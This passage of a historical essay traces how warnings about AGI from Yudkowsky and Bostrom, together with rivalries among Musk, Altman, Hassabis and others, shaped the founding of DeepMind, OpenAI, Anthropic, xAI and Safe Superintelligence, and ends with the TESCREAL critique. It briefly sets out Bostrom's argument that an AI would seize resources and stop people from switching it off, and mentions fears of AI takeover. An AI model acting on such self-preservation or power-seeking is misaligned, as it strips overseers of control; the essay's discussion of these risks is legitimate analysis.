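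Thiel seems to have done roughly that. The New Atlantis reported that, on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said it was natural to get on board and "save the world" once he found out about the singularity. Yudkowsky said that once he realised there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world. They were probably thinking of different dangers, since Thiel had worried more in his talk at the conference about the singularity arriving too late.

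Yudkowsky also reached people who had no money to give. He founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 and wrote hundreds of articles there about the dangers of AI, according to TIME (2023). Its readers became known as rationalists. Many engineers at the leading AI companies grew up reading and discussing his views, so he probably influenced the people the founders later hired at least as much as he influenced the founders.

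### How the warning reached richer and more cautious people

Yudkowsky had no degree and published mostly online, which limited who would listen to him. Nick Bostrom had debated nanotechnology on the Extropians' mailing list in 1997. By 2014 he was a professor at Oxford, and that year Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom argued that a machine of about human intelligence might improve itself until it was far more intelligent than anyone. Its goal could be almost anything, and his best-known example is a machine told to make paperclips. Whatever the goal, the machine would have reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it succeed. The paperclip machine might therefore turn the whole planet into paperclips without malfunctioning. Bostrom also thought that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage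 over every rival, so its makers would have to get its goals right before they turned it on.

A reader could take this as a reason not to build AGI, or as a reason to make sure the right people built it first. Bostrom warned that competing projects would be tempted to neglect safety. He proposed that superintelligence be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and OpenAI later used very similar wording in its Charter.

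Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that Bostrom "took Eliezer's concepts and wrapped them up in a very acceptable way". Bill Gates and Elon Musk both read Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. Goertzel, who shares few of Bostrom's fears, thinks it made AGI more acceptable even to readers who rejected its pessimism. Altman also read the book, and in the first of his 2015 posts on machine intelligence he called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who later joined OpenAI.

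In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and all three founders of DeepMind attended, along with university researchers who had mostly kept away from the subject. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. The wording helped attract signatures because a professor could sign without predicting either AGI or extinction. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants.

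The conference gave people worried about AGI allies in universities and companies. It also brought Musk and Sutskever to the same small gathering six months before the dinner that led to OpenAI. People who wanted AI developers to cooperate on safety had thus helped bring together some of the people who soon founded a competitor, although Altman was not there and nothing suggests that anyone planned OpenAI in Puerto Rico.

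Open Philanthropy was more cautious than Musk and slower to act. It was part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit the office about once a week. OpenAI had first asked only about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general funding and said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

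Open Philanthropy's staff had disagreed with OpenAI's original plan to distribute AI as widely as possible, because they thought some breakthroughs might be safer if kept secret. By 2017 they no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI. They reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that studied only the risks. They also thought that working closely with OpenAI would make safety research more respectable and create jobs for safety researchers. The same reasoning could have led Open Philanthropy to approach DeepMind, which it named as the other organisation that best fitted its criteria.

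It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. By then, the people who worried about AGI and the people building it were often friends and housemates, though these ties do not show that the grant was improper.

In 2016, Yudkowsky's own institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy "despite strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) describes a further grant of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received. One of the largest funders concerned about AGI was thus giving far more money to a company that intended to build it than to the organisation that had first warned about it.

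Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He thought the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted the approval of people known to worry about AI. In his view, each organisation would make the other look serious. The point about approval is plausible, but Hoffman underestimated how much the money mattered. The grant was more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI's non-profit through 2021, and it arrived in the year that Musk stopped his regular payments.

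### Why a warning can recruit builders

Anyone who warns about AGI first has to convince people that somebody could build it, perhaps within their lifetimes, and that it would matter more than any other technology. Yudkowsky spent much of the 2000s arguing for these claims, since most people thought AGI was science fiction. An engineer who accepts these claims already has most of the reasons to want to build AGI.

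What the engineer does next depends on whose control of AGI they fear. Some people conclude that AGI would be a disaster in careless or selfish hands, while others think it would be a disaster in anyone's hands because nobody knows how to control it. A conscientious person who holds the first belief may feel obliged to build AGI before someone careless or selfish does, especially if they also think that nobody can stop it from arriving. Altman went from asking whether anyone could stop AI to proposing a project of his own within a few lines of the first message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

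Metz and colleagues call it "a brain-stretching paradox" that the people who say they are most worried about AI are among the most determined to create it. They write that DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Mustafa Suleyman denied any contradiction, and said the goal was to reduce the harm from a useful technology rather than to stop it.

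Suleyman is right that the position is consistent. People who worry about plane crashes can reasonably design safer planes. But the position also assumes that careful people can make AGI safe, and that their joining in will not make everyone else hurry. DeepMind's founders could point to little evidence for the first assumption in 2010, and OpenAI's could point to little in 2015. As for the second, the day after its launch OpenAI raised salaries by more than half because of a rumour about DeepMind.

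In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky argued that a small, thoughtful team should build friendly AI before anyone careless built unfriendly AI. By 2023 he was telling the Bankless podcast that "it doesn't matter who gets it first", because everyone would die either way. He had dropped the part of his argument most useful to founders, but by then they had been working on AGI for years.

The warnings were also flattering. A young programmer who took them seriously could believe that the survival of the species might depend on work like theirs, and few other employers could offer that. People often compare these beliefs to religion, as Metz has. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one of the people talking to him objects that religion does not adequately explain what believers are thinking, and that he would have to understand the ideas to see why they affected these people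 as they did. That seems right for the founders. Each step from "AGI is possible" to "we should build it" is an ordinary argument that a person without any religious feeling could follow.

### Whether the founders needed Yudkowsky

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg got the wish to build AGI from Kurzweil's book, not from Yudkowsky. His co-founder Demis Hassabis was already planning a Go-playing machine in 1997, before the Singularity Institute existed. Yudkowsky may have influenced how they thought about the danger, but both men would almost certainly have tried to build AGI even if he had never written anything.

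Musk's case is less clear. According to Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), he invested $5 million in DeepMind in 2013. The next year he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". *Neuron Makers*, an anonymous history of AI, traces that speech to a philosopher's book, evidently Bostrom's, that had frightened him a few months earlier. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) credits Yudkowsky with helping to convince him.

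Both may have contributed, but Musk was worried before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and the book probably gave him better arguments for his fear. The best-documented warning to reach him came over lunch at SpaceX from Hassabis, who was raising money to build AGI. Some of what Hassabis told him may have come from Yudkowsky through Legg, though people had imagined hostile machines long before any of them.

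Altman is the founder who most plausibly would not have acted without the warnings. He was already interested in AI, and in early 2014 he wrote about it with only mild concern. A year later he recommended Bostrom and asked the head of Yudkowsky's institute to comment on drafts of his posts, and within three months of publishing them he wrote to Musk. If he had worried only about missing a business opportunity, he would probably have started or funded an ordinary company, as he did many times at Y Combinator. A non-profit with a rule about dangerous releases makes sense only for someone who took the danger seriously. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI is therefore believable, as long as Bostrom and the others who passed on and improved Yudkowsky's arguments share the credit.

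The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's importance to DeepMind is that he introduced its founders to Thiel. Metz and colleagues add that he had got them speaking slots at the 2010 Summit, which guaranteed them an invitation to the party at Thiel's house. Without both favours, Hassabis might have had to email Thiel and might not have got a reply.

Still, Goertzel could have made the same introduction to Thiel. He had employed Legg, adopted Legg's term "AGI" and done work for Thiel's hedge fund. He might not have wanted to share Thiel's money, since he had projects of his own to fund. But Hassabis had been preparing for the meeting for a year, and someone so persistent would probably have found a way to get it. Yudkowsky's most lasting contribution to the meeting came earlier, when he helped create a conference where someone who wanted to build AGI could meet an investor who took the idea seriously.

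Replacing Thiel as an investor would have been harder, because his £1.4 million was most of DeepMind's first money. But the rest came from people who were also willing to bet on AGI in 2010, so DeepMind could perhaps have started without him, with a handful of researchers, and sold games, as Hassabis's business plan proposed. In the third round, Solina Chau's firm largely filled the gap that Thiel's left.

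By then Thiel had already invested, and his reputation must have reassured later investors. His partner Luke Nosek also brought in Musk. Nobody has identified another investor who was ready to put in a similar sum in 2010. Hassabis might have found one by 2012 or 2013, when neural networks were becoming fashionable, but he would then have been competing with much richer companies to hire people. In late 2012 Google paid $44 million to hire Hinton and two of his students, after an auction that DeepMind had dropped out of early. A two-year delay could have kept DeepMind from assembling its team.

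Thiel's money thus probably determined when DeepMind started, and perhaps whether it succeeded. Yudkowsky deserves part of the credit for Thiel's investment, as do Goertzel and Kurzweil, because all three had taught Thiel to take AGI seriously. There is less reason to credit Yudkowsky's warnings about extinction. Thiel feared stagnation more than machines, and he could have backed DeepMind without accepting any of those warnings.

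OpenAI could more easily have done without Open Philanthropy's money. The grant came fifteen months after OpenAI was founded, so it played no part in the founding. Without it, OpenAI would most likely have gone to investors sooner than 2019, on worse terms. The grant's defenders go further and say that Karnofsky, as a safety-minded board member, may have slowed the company down. That is difficult to check, because much of what he did on the board is confidential.

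### What they came to think of the result

Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that its harm outweighed everything else the people involved in its launch had done in their lives, including Musk's rockets. He accused Musk of wrecking a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people developing AI, and he told Bankless that he had become alarmed in 2015.

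In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, LessWrong members argued about whether he was right. One commenter, who mostly agreed with him, said that OpenAI had created two leading AGI laboratories where there had been one, and that two are harder to coordinate. The commenter said it had also encouraged researchers to believe they should publish everything, which would make it difficult for a laboratory to be secretive and slow when that mattered, and had shown other companies what to build by publishing its work on large language models. The commenter conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, and that DeepMind would deserve about the same blame if it had come second.

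Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One pointed out that countries struggle to cooperate even on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and thought cooperating on AI would be harder because it is cheaper to develop and changes faster. Another had long assumed that the race was out of control and that nobody knew all the competitors. An OpenAI employee of more than five years wrote that the question had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times" and that people should discuss it publicly.

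The point about two laboratories is persuasive. Google and Facebook had large AI groups in 2015, but hardly anyone except DeepMind said openly that they were trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky's complaint about cooperation is weaker. The cooperation he had in mind was a few months old at most if it began in Puerto Rico, and it had not yet required anyone to give up anything they wanted.

If Altman's post is accurate, Yudkowsky was also condemning something he had helped to cause. Some of his readers defend him by saying that around 2010, AGI seemed likely to come from a finance firm or a big technology company that had never thought about the danger. They say he deserves thanks because the leaders were instead DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders had at least read the arguments.

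This defence depends on what the big companies would otherwise have done. Google bought DeepMind just over three years after it was founded, and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, so the careful founders did not keep AGI away from large companies and may have brought it to them. The founder of Google Brain thought AGI was loony, and without DeepMind, Google might have worked only on better search and translation for years. But Page already dreamed of people merging with intelligent machines, and he had the money to pursue it. If he would have pursued AGI regardless, it was useful to have people around him who worried about it.

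Karnofsky takes a middle position. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress is bad in itself because it leaves less time to prepare, but that this is not the only consideration and OpenAI had also set some important precedents. Yudkowsky thinks the founders' care matters little. TIME reports that in April 2022 he announced a new mission for MIRI, "Death With Dignity", and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. More recently, Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's management is "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. He added that none of this makes a difference and that the law should treat them all alike.

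Thiel turned against the warnings instead. Gizmodo points out that he had helped to start Yudkowsky's career, and *Thiel on AI and Racing with China* notes that he spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. By early 2023 he was complaining that the people around the Singularity Institute, who had once wanted faster progress, now wanted to slow everything down. He said he had noticed the change by 2015. At a dinner late in 2023 he reportedly told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in "that stuff". Altman "tried not to roll his eyes", according to Hagey. In a lecture in September 2025, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

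Thiel was surely exaggerating about half the company. But he had known Yudkowsky for eighteen years and had invested in the first company that Yudkowsky's introductions helped, and his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings only sped up AGI. Yudkowsky may have recruited many of the people building it, but he also made some of them doubt whether they should.

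## The view that fear of a rival's AGI drove the founders

Yudkowsky came to believe that AGI would kill everyone, whoever built it. OpenAI's founders worried more about who would build it, and they feared Demis Hassabis and Larry Page most. According to this view, the idea of AGI spread because each new laboratory frightened someone with the means to start another.

### The argument for a counterweight

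The founders never seem to have written the argument out in full, but their emails contain most of its steps:

- Somebody will build AGI, whatever anyone else does.
- Whoever builds it first may become too powerful for anyone to challenge.
- The people now in the lead would use that power badly.
- A new laboratory could catch up with them.
- The new laboratory would use the power better, even once it was winning.
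- It would not create more danger, by making everyone hurry, than it removed.

Anyone who accepts all of this and can start a laboratory has a strong reason to do so. Hardly anyone wants a single company to rule the world, though people can disagree about what counts as using power badly. The other claims are empirical, and in 2015 the founders had little evidence for most of them. Events have since clearly supported only the claim about catching up, because OpenAI caught up with Google. Nobody yet knows whether the first AGI would give its owner lasting power. That depends largely on how quickly it could improve itself. If progress were gradual, a competitor a few months behind could still resist.

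If the first AGI makes its owner impossible to challenge, a new laboratory that wins the race is as dangerous as the rival it was meant to stop. OpenAI's founders at first hoped for a balance of power. In March 2016, while preparing answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*, Greg Brockman suggested to Elon Musk that many AI agents with similar abilities could "keep any one bad actor in check". A laboratory can also restrain itself through its board and its rules, but the founders tried and failed to agree on such rules in 2017.

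### Musk's fear of DeepMind

On 19 February 2016, Musk told Ilya Sutskever and Brockman that DeepMind was becoming more likely every year to create "a deep mind". He thought the probability might stay below 50% for two or three years but would probably pass 10%. Sutskever, who knew the research far better than Musk did, replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during its legal fight with Musk.

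Two days later, Brockman asked Musk how much to offer recruits. Musk told him to pay whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as adding that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be terrible because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His objection had some basis, since Hassabis did hope that one careful team would develop AGI, but Musk gave no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anyone.

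Musk was also afraid of Google's size. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He wanted OpenAI to be Google's opposite, which he took to mean an "open-source nonprofit," according to Aaj News.

### The 2017 negotiation over control

As a non-profit, OpenAI had too little money to compete easily with Google. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that the Google Brain research group had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for training neural networks. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. He thought the hardware for AGI would eventually cost less than $10 billion, but that was still far more than OpenAI could expect from donors.

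Brockman noted that month that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Musk then sent him an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, saying that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and suggested that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some unknown later date, a government project. On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders negotiated for the following six weeks over who would control the new company.

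Sam Altman testified that Musk at first suggested taking 90% of OpenAI's shares for himself, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. Musk later asked for less, but always for a majority, which Brockman and Sutskever were willing to accept. Local News Matters reports that the two proposed giving Musk a bare majority and themselves 11% each. Musk said he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He also wanted to be chief executive.

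In mid-September, Musk proposed a seven-person board, with four directors appointed by him and the other three seats held by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because new investors and independent directors would expand the board to twelve or sixteen people. On a board of sixteen, his appointees would have a quarter of the votes. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's appointees could therefore have blocked the expansion, so his control would have ended quickly only if he allowed it to.

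The other founders wanted a firmer guarantee. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). He also testified that when the co-founders asked Musk who would control the company if he died, Musk answered that control should perhaps pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit when he gave this account, but Sutskever and Brockman had objected to Musk's control in writing during those discussions, long before the lawsuit.

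They did so on 20 September, in an email to Musk and Altman with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one, so they told Musk it was a bad idea to set up "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They admitted that they had nearly accepted his terms anyway, because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They also had not thought seriously about what would happen if OpenAI succeeded, because it seemed "so hubristic". They had doubts about Altman, who also wanted to be chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

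In the email, Brockman and Sutskever finally judged themselves and their partners by the standard they had applied to DeepMind. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever promised to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

Altman said he still liked the non-profit structure. Two days later Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, reported that the plan for a company had "irked" Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy director on OpenAI's board. Altman had told her that Karnofsky might give more if OpenAI stayed a charity, and had mentioned $100 million, which was a hundredth of Sutskever's upper estimate of the hardware cost.

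### Tesla and Musk's departure

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives the company's side of what happened next. In October, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the non-profit. They would have to give him two more board seats and promise not to quit for some time or recruit colleagues for another venture. They never agreed, because they feared that the charity would run short of money while Musk built a competitor at Tesla, his car company.

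Musk then proposed to merge OpenAI into Tesla. In his journal on 6 November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever would have liked a for-profit company but "prefer the non-profit to tesla". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", although they did not remove him. Less than two years after Musk wrote about his stress over DeepMind, his co-founders feared him as a competitor.

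The Tesla plan is hard to reconcile with Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Musk ran Tesla, which has a duty to its shareholders, as Brockman and Sutskever had pointed out in September. He defended the plan as the only way to raise enough money, writing on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, told him that nothing else seemed able to reach Google's scale within ten years. Musk forwarded this advice to Brockman and Sutskever, adding that even with Tesla, the chance of being "a counterweight to Google" was small but not zero.

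Karpathy also warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might make things worse, because Google could copy every advance and run it on far more computers. The founders had hoped that open research would weaken the leader, but the company with the most hardware could benefit most from it.

Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead, and to keep it a non-profit if possible. He told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and should refuse to join a "down-to-the-wire race" that might destroy the world. Musk left the board in February 2018 and told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk's departure raised the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore"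 approach.

That December, Musk said that unless OpenAI changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant next to Google was 0%. He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI did need billions, but he wrongly thought it could not raise them.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Many had led the work on GPT-3, a large language model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons in general terms. They feared rapid progress would start "competitive races" and lead companies or countries to use untrustworthy AI systems. They also thought safety researchers needed access to the most powerful models, because some dangers might not appear in weaker ones. They could have done safety research at OpenAI, so presumably they doubted that OpenAI would put safety first.

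Anthropic promised restraint and generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it at first for safety research. It began to offer Claude to the public only after other companies' public models had come closer to it in capability.

The company called its goal "transformative AI" rather than AGI, which emphasizes AI's effects on the world. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, prefers "powerful AI". *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes his complaint that "AGI" is imprecise and has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype".

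By January 2026, Anthropic was openly arguing for a counterweight. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about how Anthropic's model should behave, describes the company's work as "a calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others who care less. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called humanity's passage through this period "turbulent and inevitable". But Anthropic is helping to build powerful AI, so it cannot attribute its arrival entirely to others.

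Musk distrusted OpenAI by the time he founded xAI in March 2023. In October 2022, he had texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", because he had funded much of its early work when it was a charity. In February 2023, Altman told him that his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). Also in March 2023, he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for six months. xAI said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe and presented its AI as more truthful than its competitors' systems.

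Musk testified in 2026 that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. Axios reports that he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after a failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI. He had prepared a 52-page document for the board in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to 97.9 WEVE, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The new company's goal goes beyond AGI. Its founders promised to build safe superintelligence as their first and only product, so that commercial pressure would not distract them.

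Fear of a rival only partly explains the founding of Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever first tried to replace OpenAI's leader, and started another laboratory only when that failed. His public case for the new company was mostly about commercial pressure and said little about who would control what it built. Anthropic's founders also wanted to study the strongest models, a reason that did not depend on fear of any particular rival.

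Fear of rivals can explain how one AGI company became several, but not how the first one started, because DeepMind had no serious competitor to fear in 2010. Most of the later founders knew their rivals well. Musk had invested in DeepMind and helped to start OpenAI, and the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had worked under Altman. They may have distrusted their rivals because of what they had seen, because of old quarrels, or both.

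### Whether ambition came first

Sceptics think that the founders wanted to build AGI themselves and used fear as an excuse. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt made this case against Musk in court, telling the jury, "What he cares about is Elon Musk being on top." Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, agrees that Musk's AI projects were always about control. It points out that he predicted on X in March 2026 that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, then said under oath less than eight weeks later that Tesla had no concrete plans to pursue it.

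Fear and ambition can both lead a person to start a laboratory, but someone who is only afraid of Google should be glad to support any trustworthy competitor, while an ambitious person will want to run it. Musk acted more like the ambitious person. He stopped funding OpenAI when he could not get control on his terms, and in 2023 he founded another company although Anthropic already existed. He may have distrusted Anthropic too, but if he distrusted every laboratory except his own, his case is not good evidence that fear drove the founders.

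Money seems to have mattered less to Musk than control. He received no shares for his donations, and OpenAI says he later turned down several offers of equity. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman explained Musk's behaviour by saying that he did not trust others with important decisions and had made it a rule to join only ventures he controlled. If Altman is right, Musk could sincerely have feared Hassabis and still been unable to share power with anyone who agreed with him.

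Brockman's motives were mixed as well. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quotes a journal entry from the 2017 talks in which he asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose and, soon afterwards, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" He evidently wanted both to protect humanity from a dictator and to get rich, and refusing Musk served both aims.

The private messages show that the founders did not invent their fear for the public. Musk wrote about DeepMind in 2016, eight years before he sued OpenAI, to people who were unlikely to be impressed by a show of fear. But people also write private messages to get others to act. When Altman suggested in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, he was writing to Musk, who had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Musk described his stress in a message urging Brockman to spend more on recruits.

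The published record is also incomplete. Lawyers on both sides chose much of it, and OpenAI blacked out parts of the emails it released. In one court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting, in 2017, an "essentially philanthropic" organisation. OpenAI then published the rest of the sentence, in which he asked how to turn the non-profit into a company.

People don't write journals to persuade a reader, but they may use them to try out thoughts they later reject. Brockman told the court that his journal was not a straightforward log of his actions or feelings, according to *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court*. These documents are better evidence of what the founders noticed and argued about than of which motive was decisive.

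### Whether more laboratories meant a faster race

Even a sincere fear can lead to a bad decision. The main objection to founding a second laboratory as a counterweight is that it makes the first one hurry, and hurried engineers are more likely to build something nobody can control. Suppose a lone leader has a 20% chance of becoming a tyrant and a 10% chance of causing a fatal accident. If a competitor halves the first risk but doubles the second, the total stays at 30%. These numbers are invented. The founders had no real ones, but they needed some idea of both risks to know whether a new laboratory would help.

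Whether a competing lab helps also depends on which danger a person fears. *The Enlightened Absolutists* distinguishes three fears: that a person like Musk could become a dictator by controlling AGI, that a government could use it to crush opposition, and that the AI itself could take over. A competing lab may help against an ambitious founder, but it does little about an AI that nobody can control, and it may give a government another lab to seize. OpenAI's founders often moved between these dangers as if a competing lab would address them all.

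Anthropic admits that it faces this problem. In its 2023 statement, it said it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying outdated models. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objects that the company does not discuss the strong incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to go faster, or how other laboratories would react to it. The objection about incentives is fair, because OpenAI's founders had also stated good intentions.

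Laboratories could also avoid a dangerous race by merging, and OpenAI had promised to do so, if necessary, with an organisation that shared its values. In November 2023, after firing Altman, its remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed the discussions in testimony. The merger did not happen, and Altman returned within days. Within a year, Sutskever had started another laboratory.

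In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The heads of several competing laboratories then began to call for a slower pace themselves. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

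These men had spent ten years starting or running laboratories partly because they did not trust one another. A law that bound all of them is a more promising remedy than another laboratory because it would not require that trust. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors.

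## The view that AGI is a myth that serves its sellers

OpenAI's founders feared Google because they expected somebody to build AGI and thought it would make its owner enormously powerful. Some critics doubt both beliefs and argue that AI companies have gained money and influence by spreading them, whether or not the founders were sincere. Their criticisms concern where the idea came from, how believers reason and what companies gain from it, and evidence against one criticism may not refute the others.

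### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the goal of AGI to seven overlapping movements. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher who was part of this community for years before turning against it. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they needed an acronym because they kept having to list several movements to describe one person. Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

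| Movement | What its followers believe | People associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity would be good, and people should help to bring it about | Ray Kurzweil, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky |
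| Cosmism | People will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | MacAskill, Bostrom |

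According to Gebru and Torres, all seven descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres describe transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics. The first wave relied on selective breeding over many generations, while transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering and other technologies could let people choose to change themselves within one generation.

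They also argue that the old prejudices survived. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, cites 1996 messages in which leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds that prominent people in these movements have supported the work of Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a racist.

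Gebru told Truthdig she was surprised to find that the connection between eugenics and AGI was "direct". Her main example was Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI, wanted to build "transhuman AGI", and in 2010 published *A Cosmist Manifesto* about remaking the universe.

The rest of the evidence is about money. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million and invested in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, most of it from people linked to the seven movements. That included $500 million from the cryptocurrency businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a well-known effective altruist. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

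Gebru and Torres's thesis is about the people who set the goals of AGI work and pay for it. They do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs, and they accept that many researchers may not know how close they are to people who do.

### Whether ideology explains what the founders did

This history doesn't show whether anyone can build AGI. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers use every day without sharing his views on breeding. Yet *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think the origins of the worry about AGI undermine its moral and intellectual legitimacy.

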